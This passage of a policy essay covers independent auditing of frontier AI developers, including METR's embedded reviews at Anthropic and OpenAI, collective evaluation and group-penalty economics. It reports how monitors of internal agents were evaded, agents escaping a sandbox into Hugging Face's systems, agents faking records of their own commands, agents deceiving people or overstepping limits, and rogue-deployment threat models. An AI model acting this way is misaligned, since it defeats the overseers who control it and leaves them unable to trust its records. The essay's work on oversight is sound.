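Finally, reviewers have to come back and check whether the developer fixed the problems, because otherwise the public has only the developer's word that it did. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found weaknesses in the system as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

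### Why the unit should be the company

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

One problem is portfolio blindness, in which the auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer runs many systems at once, including research models, versions built for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not cover its contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. An auditor who tested only the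 public product during those eleven months could have found the filters working and missed the gap.

Configuration drift happens when the developer changes the settings around a model after the audit. Suppose an auditor tests a model that has no web access and sits behind a strict filter. A month later, the developer loosens the filter and connects the model to the web. The audit no longer describes what people are using, even though the model is the same. This differs from the Llama 4 episode, where one name covered two models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change.

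A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but help when somebody splits the request across several, or when software links dozens of its answers into a longer task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

The last error is to judge a company's security by its public product alone. A company may defend that product well but leave its stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor found in the product.

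To avoid these errors, an auditor has to look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters partly because records of its use can point to a training run that nobody mentioned. Governance includes who approves a release, who writes the safety documents, and what those people stand to gain or lose. If interviews show that one department habitually cuts corners, the auditor can examine that department more closely.

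### Four levels of assurance

A company-wide audit can still be shallow, so readers need to know how much confidence to place in it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside testing of several model versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
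| 2: Moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, computing records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentations | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
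| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks have never thought of |

Auditors at the two lower levels may find mistakes but are unlikely to find deliberate deception. At the limited level, they take the company's statements largely at face value. At the moderate level, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and may rerun some of the company's own tests. But they still assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest and that the company is not deceiving them. A company hiding a breach will try to make both assumptions false.

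Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious breach, and then an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing wrong. If the audit would catch only 10% of concealed breaches, the reader's estimate should fall only to about 18%. If it would catch 80%, the estimate should fall to about 5%. An audit that misses most concealed breaches can still catch many honest mistakes. If it would catch 60% of those, a clean report should lower the estimated chance of an unnoticed fault from 20% to about 9%.

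In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the limited level could be achieved immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI generally, and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They guessed that the high level might be possible by early 2027 and the very high level by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Even the high level would not satisfy a very sceptical party in a high-stakes situation, such as a government deciding whether to trust a rival power's AI companies.

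The main obstacle is probably technical rather than financial. Nobody has yet shown how to account reliably for all of a large company's computing, or how to prove that its logs are complete. A $5 million annual audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the state laws count as large, 1% of its revenue.

### Reviewers who work inside the developer

An embedded assessment gives outside reviewers access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that reviewers need this access to judge how a developer uses AI internally, because the risks depend on live systems that change constantly. If the developer builds a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders, the copy might not match the one its staff use. Reviewers on site can also ask an engineer about an odd result the same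 day.

Amodei has said that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later also committed to employee-like access. Both promises leave open the details of this access, which Charnock and colleagues divide into seven choices.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
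|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment; other areas | At least the first three |
| How to gather information | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period; until the team completes agreed tests; continuously | Continuously |
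| When to visit | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access rights; security rules; reviewers' independence; legal protection | All four, in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
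| Where to take serious concerns | No formal route; a senior safety employee; the board or another oversight body; government | The senior employee, then the board, with a route to government as the practice matures |

How long the reviewers stay and when they come probably matter most for catching a hidden breach. A visit of fixed length is easy to plan, but it may end just as the reviewers find something worth pursuing. If they come on a known schedule, the developer can tidy its files and prepare its staff. If the developer chooses the date, it may invite them when it expects a good result. Reviewers can also come after a serious incident or a major change, when the risk has risen, but many such events are visible only inside the company, so they depend on the developer to report them.

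Unannounced visits make it harder to stage a good impression. Nuclear inspectors, American drug regulators and British food hygiene officers all use them. They also fit the advice from inspection games, which is to announce how often inspections happen but keep the dates secret. But surprise visits are awkward to arrange at an AI company, because reviewers may need background checks, managed laptops and supervision before they can see anything sensitive. Surprise also adds little when the evidence is hard to doctor at short notice.

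Keeping inspectors on site continuously removes the gaps between visits. Regulators already do this in other industries. A federal inspector must be present whenever a US meat plant slaughters animals for human food, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest US banks. A resident team at an AI developer would come to know the systems well and could check whether a repair still worked three months later.

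A company can still hide things from reviewers who work on site. Staff may censor themselves or move delicate conversations to channels the team cannot see. A resident team could regain some of the benefit of surprise by choosing at random, without notice, which logs to pull and which engineers to interview. This would take much less preparation than an unannounced visit from outside, because the team would already have its clearances and laptops. The team may also grow too friendly with its hosts, so Charnock et al. suggest that off-site colleagues periodically review its findings.

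### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

In the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026, trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic patched. According to METR (2026), none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

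Charnock and colleagues describe three of the weaknesses. Anthropic monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool, so an agent could avoid the monitors by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. The system also missed "subagent" calls, in which one agent hands work to another. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even when Rein had warned them about the attack. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours of hearing about it.

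Rein, playing a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with only modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been reading Rein's notes and brainstorming. METR (2026) therefore concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

In the pilot, one person tested part of one company's monitoring once, with only a tentative plan to return. METR's public account does not mention any test of whether someone at Anthropic reviews the alarms and acts on them in time. It also describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix a fault.

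The assessment at OpenAI followed a failure in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site investigating the models' behaviour. The first data they received had limitations, and OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in July and August.

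They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and 1.2 million message-board entries. That was far too much for a few people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This AI-assisted work cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire limited-assurance audit.

METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking records of their own commands, so a transcript could differ from what the agent had done. A reviewer of an AI developer may therefore face false records that no employee created. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators also could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure.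 OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms.

The incident also shows why reviewers should ask what a reassuring monitoring statistic covers. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was not monitored. But the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which the break-in began. An embedded team might have found that gap earlier by asking for a list of everything the monitors skipped.

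### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the limited level. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, again with an unredacted copy, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

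The review in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic's February report had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) judged that the survey showed little, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

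METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. If it had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer that stated only whether it agreed with the conclusion would have hidden this problem. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to refer to the first. Without a published review of the original report, a developer could fix its mistakes during the review and leave no public trace of them.

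Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, received reviews of very different depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much more evidence for the section on automated research. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. This was roughly nine times the effort of the March pilot. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

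In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

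The public wording understated the acceleration without stating anything clearly false, and METR could tell only because it had the private version for comparison. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold by then.

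METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied that review, estimated that Anthropic's recent rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details might help its rivals make faster progress. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether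 METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Amodei's proposed limits might not have changed much, because most of this material could count as commercially sensitive.

Anthropic also narrowed the review while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion on it. The company may have had an innocent reason, but a developer with something to hide could do the same. The public learned of the change only because METR disclosed it.

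METR's main criticisms in these reviews concerned weak evidence, a miscounted answer and an understated figure, the kinds of fault that reviews at the lower assurance levels can catch. The reviews are good evidence that outside review improves what a developer tells the public, but they show very little about how often developers conceal breaches, because reviews this limited would probably miss most concealment. Anthropic is also an unusual case, since it invited the scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers in a similar exercise, but reported on them as a group.

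### Developers' objections

Developers' most obvious worry is that embedded reviewers might learn trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, or overhear conversations unrelated to the review. Charnock and colleagues reply that the company can issue its own laptops, log what reviewers do, screen the notes they take away, and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, a reviewer might pose less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival straight away.

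Some of these safeguards could also keep a breach hidden. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers physically apart from work that is irrelevant to the assessment. A developer with an undeclared project will presumably call it irrelevant or not mention it. It would be safer to let reviewers look widely inside the building and control what they take out.

Legal risk is harder to address. Reviewers' notes and reports can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a developer that volunteers for review may end up worse off than one that refuses. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A contract can require reviewers to warn the developer of any legal demand for their material, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep it confidential. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will have to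 accept much of the remaining risk, because a review that could never reveal wrongdoing would provide no assurance.

They also mention exit clauses as a way to make developers more willing to take part. This is a poor trade-off for detecting hidden breaches, because the developers with the worst findings have the most reason to leave. A legal duty to undergo review, like the one in Illinois, works better because a company covered by the law can't avoid exposure by staying out.

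The objection about staff time is the easiest to answer. Engineers have to explain their systems, and someone has to vet and supervise the visitors, but much of this resembles taking on a new employee. Standard contracts and a single liaison would reduce the work, and the evidence from the review could also support the summaries of internal risk that California already requires. An undetected weakness can disrupt a developer's work far more than a review would. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "temporarily slowed model development" and caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

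The shortage of qualified reviewers may limit these reviews more than the patience of developers' staff does. METR spent most of its eleven weeks at Anthropic on one question about that company. Keeping a team of the same size at each of five developers all year would take about 24 times as much work.

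## Evaluating developers as a group

Readers of a collective evaluation might learn that some companies leave many of their AI agents unmonitored, but not which companies. This anonymity makes it safer for a developer to reveal a problem to the evaluator, but also to break a promise.

### What changes when nobody is named

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its safeguards does not work. An outside evaluator could help it find the cause, which would be worth $30 million to the developer. If the evaluator then named the developer in public, the developer would lose $100 million in cancelled contracts, so it would not ask for help. If the evaluator reported only that one of four developers had a broken safeguard, customers might suspect all four equally. The developer would then lose $25 million, which is less than the help is worth, so it would do better to ask.

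The smaller loss also makes a deliberate breach more attractive. If a developer gains $20 million from a breach but forfeits that gain when caught, a $100 million loss deters the breach at any detection probability above 17%, while a $25 million loss deters it only above 44%. The three innocent developers also lose $25 million each.

If an evaluator reports that at least one developer in a group is hiding a serious breach, readers can reasonably suspect the innocent developers too. Suppose a reader thinks that each of four developers has a 20% chance of hiding such a breach, independently of the others. After the report, the reader should raise the estimate for each to about 34% (0.2 divided by 1 − 0.8⁴).

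Withholding developers' names encourages candour but weakens deterrence, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the kind of breach. When a developer hasn't noticed a fault, withholding its name does little harm and may help reveal the fault sooner. A developer that is deliberately breaking a promise probably won't confess to an evaluator under any publication rule, so withholding its name achieves little and removes a reason to comply.

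### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each AI company separately and combine the results into regular public assessments of whether the industry "in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). Each also answered questions about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, says the public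 report is over 300 pages long.

METR asked whether a company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises the evidence on each.

To assess the agents' means, METR used several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

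The evidence on motive included incidents the companies reported privately to METR. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the monitors varied in quality and an attacker could disable or fool them. The most advanced models still needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so monitors that read this reasoning were likely to work.

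METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

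METR said that the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier work with AI companies. The companies may have been more open because the findings covered them as a group, but METR did not test this explanation, and the companies may instead have come to trust METR more.

### What readers could learn about one company

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but told them it was giving notice, not asking for permission. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

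Each company could also leave without public notice, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth developer had joined, read a damning private report and left, the public report would still have listed four participants, and readers would not have known about the fifth. The remaining group would also have looked safer than the industry was. An evaluator could prevent this by publishing the list of participants before the work begins.

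Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves or have METR make it anonymous. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But those conclusions were about the industry as a whole. If one company had left half of its agents unmonitored, METR could have removed that fact and still written, correctly, that the quality of monitoring varied. Readers would then have missed a very important fact about that company.

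METR itself sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It said that its need for good working relationships had influenced both these choices and the offer of a silent exit. A reader who commented on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR also relies on the companies for model access and tokens (units of model use) for its research, according to its website.

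An outsider could therefore learn that Google, for example, took part, and that agents inside the participating companies plausibly had the means to start a small rogue deployment, but not whether Google's monitors were better or worse than Meta's. METR also did not check whether each company had kept the promises in its safety framework, so even a very reassuring report would have been weak evidence about hidden breaches. In its May review of Anthropic's own risk report, by contrast, METR directed every criticism at a named company.

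Anthropic was also the exception in the group report, where METR included the results of David Rein's test of Anthropic's monitoring under the company's name. An Anthropic employee had arranged the test. In METR's summary of that spring's work, Anthropic is the only company named as having monitoring weaknesses. A casual reader could conclude that Anthropic had the worst monitors, when it may only have been the most willing to have them tested. If openness makes a company look worse, the next one may decline a similar test.

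### Penalising the whole group

A regulator could restore some deterrence by fining every member of a group when any member commits a breach. Economists have studied this idea mainly for water pollution, where an inspector can measure the fertiliser in a river but cannot tell which farm it came from.

Suppose a regulator can tell that one of six developers has committed a breach, but not which one. The breach earned that company $20 million, and the regulator can't confiscate the gain because it doesn't know who has it. If the six split a $21 million penalty equally, the guilty company pays $3.5 million and keeps a profit of $16.5 million. The penalty deters the breach only if each company's share exceeds $20 million, which requires a total above $120 million. Innocent companies pay five sixths of that total, whether the regulator imposes one shared penalty or six separate penalties of just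 over $20 million each.

If the regulator notices the breach only some of the time, the penalty has to be larger. With n companies, a gain of g and a detection probability of p, the total penalty must exceed

n × g / p.

With six companies and a detection probability of 50%, that is $240 million.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed the general problem. When a team shares the results of its work, each member bears only part of the loss from their own slacking, so each is tempted to free-ride on the others. Holmstrom argued that an outsider can correct this by running an incentive scheme in which the money paid in need not equal the money paid out to the members. In the example, if the regulator collected $126 million from the six developers and then returned it to them in equal shares, no developer would lose money, so the penalty would not deter them.

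A fixed group penalty also fails to deter a developer that expects a rival to commit a breach, because the developer expects to pay the penalty whatever it does. Kathleen Segerson's 1988 proposal avoids this problem. As Karp, an economist at Berkeley, describes it, the regulator taxes each firm on the total pollution from all of them. In the AI example, each breach by any company would add $21 million to every company's bill. A developer's own breach would then cost it more than it gained, however many breaches its rivals committed. If all six companies committed one breach each, every company would owe $126 million.

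Both schemes apply when a regulator can detect a breach but can't identify who committed it. This is common with river pollution but probably rare with AI. An evaluator who finds that a safety test is missing from a developer's files already knows which developer is responsible, so there is no need to punish anyone else. A group penalty might make sense if, say, an AI agent attacked a hospital and investigators could only narrow the source down to six developers.

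### Laboratory tests of group penalties

The economist John Spraggon tested Segerson's idea in a 2002 experiment and reused the design in later work. Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, put participants in groups of six. Each chose a number x, which represented pollution, up to a personal maximum m. The group's target was a total, X, of 150. Each participant earned

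25 − 0.002 × (m − x)² − 0.3 × (X − 150).

The middle term is the cost of polluting less than the maximum. The last term is the group charge, which becomes a bonus if the total falls below 150. Polluting one more unit saves a participant roughly 0.004 × (m − x) and adds 0.3 to the charge. The saving and the added charge are equal when m − x is 75, so a participant with a maximum of 100 does best by polluting 25 units, whatever the others do. Six such participants produce exactly 150 units, compared with 600 if they all ignored the charge.

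In some groups, all six had a maximum of 100. In others, three had a maximum of 125 and three had a maximum of 75. Spraggon also varied what participants knew about one another. These were the average group totals:

| Group | Knew group size and everyone's payoffs | Knew group size only | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical maximums | 158 | 175 | 151 |
| Different maximums | 170 | 175 | 197 |

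Each average comes from only three sessions, so the smaller differences may be chance. But every average is far closer to 150 than to 600, so the group charge clearly worked on the total. It worked less well on individuals. According to Spraggon, several experiments found that such schemes bring groups to the target but do not lead each person to the best choice. Success also depends on the scheme. A different group incentive that Nalbantian and Schotter tested in 1997 failed to bring groups to the target.

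Individual mistakes matter less for pollution than they would for AI. Suppose everyone in a group with different maximums chose 25. The total would be exactly 150, but those with the higher maximum would have cut too much and the others too little. The group would still achieve 89% of the possible benefit by Spraggon's measure. One farm's extra care can make up for another's neglect because their fertiliser ends up in the same river. But if one AI developer loses control of a dangerous model, the care taken by five rivals does not undo the harm.

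A regulator could also pick one member of the group at random and make it pay the whole fine. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004) compared this with a shared fine. The participants were 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which often share a river basin, and 74 students. They played in pairs, and each player chose to clean up zero to three units of pollution. Each pair had a target of four units. If a pair missed the target, either the two players split a fine of 34 points or one of them, chosen at random, paid all of it.

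If both players cleaned two units, each earned 74 points. If one player cut back to one unit while the other kept cleaning two, the cheat earned 72 and the honest player earned 32. Cheating therefore lowered the cheat's earnings by only 2 points but the honest player's by 42. A player who expected the partner to clean only one unit also did best to clean one, earning 47 points instead of 32. The game thus had a good equilibrium, in which both players met the target, and a bad one, in which both cleaned one unit because neither trusted the other to clean two.

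Participants played five rounds in pairs under one kind of fine, then five rounds with new partners under the other. The table shows how often both players in a pair chose two units.

| Players | First game | Both chose two | Second game | Both chose two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of managers | Shared fine | 25% | Random fine | 60% |
| 21 pairs of students | Shared fine | 35% | Random fine | 47% |
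| 16 pairs of students | Random fine | 36% | Shared fine | 59% |

Whichever fine came second did better, so practice seems to have mattered more than the kind of fine. Alpízar and colleagues reached the same conclusion, although their statistical test of it is doubtful. Their pooled count for the last group of students is 105 rounds under the random fine, but 16 pairs playing five rounds each would make only 80.

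The managers were more cautious than the students. Under the shared fine, they missed the target in about a third of rounds, compared with about half for the students who also started with that fine. Every manager who paid the random fine cleaned more in later rounds, but only about half of the fined students did, many of them for just one round. This suggests companies may respond to group penalties better than student experiments imply. But the managers were playing for about $6, and a player with only one partner can work out from the result what the partner did.

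Some participants complained privately that the random fine could punish a player who had met the target. A developer would presumably make the same complaint in court.

### When the companies talk to one another

Alpízar and colleagues asked their participants not to communicate. But frontier developers share customers and investors, and their executives meet, so the developers may be able to coordinate their response to a group penalty.

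*Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* (Millock and Salanié, 2005) models the effect of cooperation among companies that are charged as a group. A company acting alone considers only its own bill, whereas companies that maximise their joint profits count what a breach adds to everyone's. Suppose each breach adds $3.5 million to the bill of each of six developers. A developer acting alone would accept that charge for a $20 million gain, but a cooperating group would not, because the breach would cost its members $21 million in total. When all six cooperate, the charge per company needed to deter a breach is a sixth of what it would otherwise be.

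A charge set for companies that act alone is too high for a group that cooperates. In Spraggon's game, six participants who can each choose a pollution level of up to 100 earn 13.75 each if they all choose 25. If they agreed to choose zero, the regulator would pay a bonus that raised their earnings to 50 each, and they would cut pollution by more than it was worth.

The regulator usually cannot tell how well a group cooperates. Millock and Salanié therefore propose that it offer each group a choice between a low group charge and individual monitoring with a normal charge on each firm's own pollution. In their model, cooperative groups choose the low group charge and the rest choose individual monitoring, so the regulator does not have to pay to monitor firms in cooperative groups.

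A group measure can also lead members to police one another. Arya, Fellingham and Glover, in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, show that judging managers on joint results gives each a reason to monitor the others and a way to punish them. Millock and Salanié describe an example from the Ankleshwar Industrial Estate in Gujarat, India, which has more than 400 chemical plants. To protect the estate's reputation, the plants' own association used small fees and fines to make members clean up. AI developers would struggle to police one another because they cannot see their rivals' internal tests, whereas neighbours on an industrial estate can see and smell what the plant next door releases.

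Cooperation could also help developers hide breaches. In Millock and Salanié's model, the regulator measures total pollution itself, so firms can cut their bills only by polluting less. If an AI regulator relied on evidence from developers, they could cut their bills by agreeing to report less. Each developer would have more reason to discourage a rival from confessing the more it stood to lose from the confession.

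Governments have rarely tried group charges. The closest American example that Millock and Salanié found is Florida's Everglades Forever Act, which automatically raises land taxes if the area misses a joint target for reducing phosphorus. A regulator could also keep the charge in reserve. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) models a voluntary programme in which a group tax takes effect only if the polluters miss the goal. An AI regulator could similarly accept a voluntary collective evaluation for now, and impose individual audits on every company if too few take part or if known problems go unfixed.

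### The Paris Agreement's combination

The Paris climate agreement combines individual and collective evaluation and imposes no penalties. Each state sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, much as each AI developer writes its own safety framework. The state must then report on its progress.

Experts review each state's report individually and name the state in their review. They examine the state's emissions inventory and its progress towards its target, check whether the information follows the agreed guidelines, and identify what the state should improve, as PATPA's *Technical Expert Review* (2026) explains. They can work from their desks or visit the country.

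Other governments then question the state. In the June 2026 session, 37 states answered questions, according to UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026). They received 182 written questions beforehand, all from seven parties to the agreement: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. During the meeting, 24 parties asked 148 more. There was no time to answer 42 of these, so the states were invited to answer them in writing. The UN publishes the questions and answers, so evasive replies remain public.

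Finally, the parties take stock together. Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Compilation of mandates and provisions related to the Global stocktake* (2023), limits this exercise to "collective progress". C2ES's *Designing the Global Stocktake* (2017) observed that such an exercise is poorly suited to naming and shaming, and suggested appealing to states' pride instead.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee deals with states that fail to file targets or reports, but it may not punish them. Most parties thought sanctions would discourage states from joining, as Ibrahim, Maljean-Dubois and Owley explain in *The Paris Agreement Compliance Mechanism*. In 2025 the committee held its first direct consultations, with four states. It also published an anonymized list of the difficulties that states had reported in preparing their targets and reports, according to UN Climate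 Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025).

States have cooperated with much of this. By November 2026, 140 of the agreement's nearly 200 parties had filed their first progress report, experts had completed 112 reviews and 80 states had faced questions from their peers. The first reports had been due at the end of 2024, although the poorest countries and small island states could file when they chose. These counts come from a draft, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (UNFCCC, 2026). The parties failed to adopt it because of a dispute over fossil fuels, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

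The same draft projected about 2.6°C of warming even if every state carried out its plan in full, well above the 1.5°C that the parties are trying to stay close to. A collective evaluation can expose a shortfall like this, which no review of a single state would reveal. But each state can reply that it is keeping its own promise. AI developers could be in the same position if they all followed their safety frameworks but the frameworks together were too weak.

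Members can also leave. C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026) lists the withdrawal of the United States among the pressures that have made agreement harder to reach. That withdrawal was public, whereas a developer could have quit METR's pilot without anyone outside knowing.

The individual reviews matter because states, like companies, tend to overrate themselves. Under the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics, states score their own preparedness, and some also invite outside experts to assess it. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond* (Voigt and Foster, 2024) reports that the states' own scores are an estimated 20% higher than the experts'. The public may never see the experts' scores, because the experts need the state's consent to publish their findings. A collective evaluation that only added up the members' own answers would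 have the same bias as those answers.

A similar system for AI would review each developer individually, let the other developers question it, and publish an overall assessment of the industry. Rivals might ask better questions than governments do, because an engineer who has found a gap in one company's monitoring would know to ask whether another company has the same gap. But rivals would also use their questions to try to learn trade secrets, and six companies that all have something to hide might tacitly agree to avoid hard questions. An independent evaluator could reduce both problems by collecting the questions, adding its own and reading the confidential answers.

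### Vouching for members without inspecting them

A group's good reputation can protect members that have not earned it. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry faced public anger and the threat of stricter laws. Its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, under which members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years, the programme did not require outsiders to check whether they did.

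Millock and Salanié mention Responsible Care as a case where peer pressure might make companies comply. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested this in 2000 by comparing the toxic emissions of members and non-members. They found that companies with worse records were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

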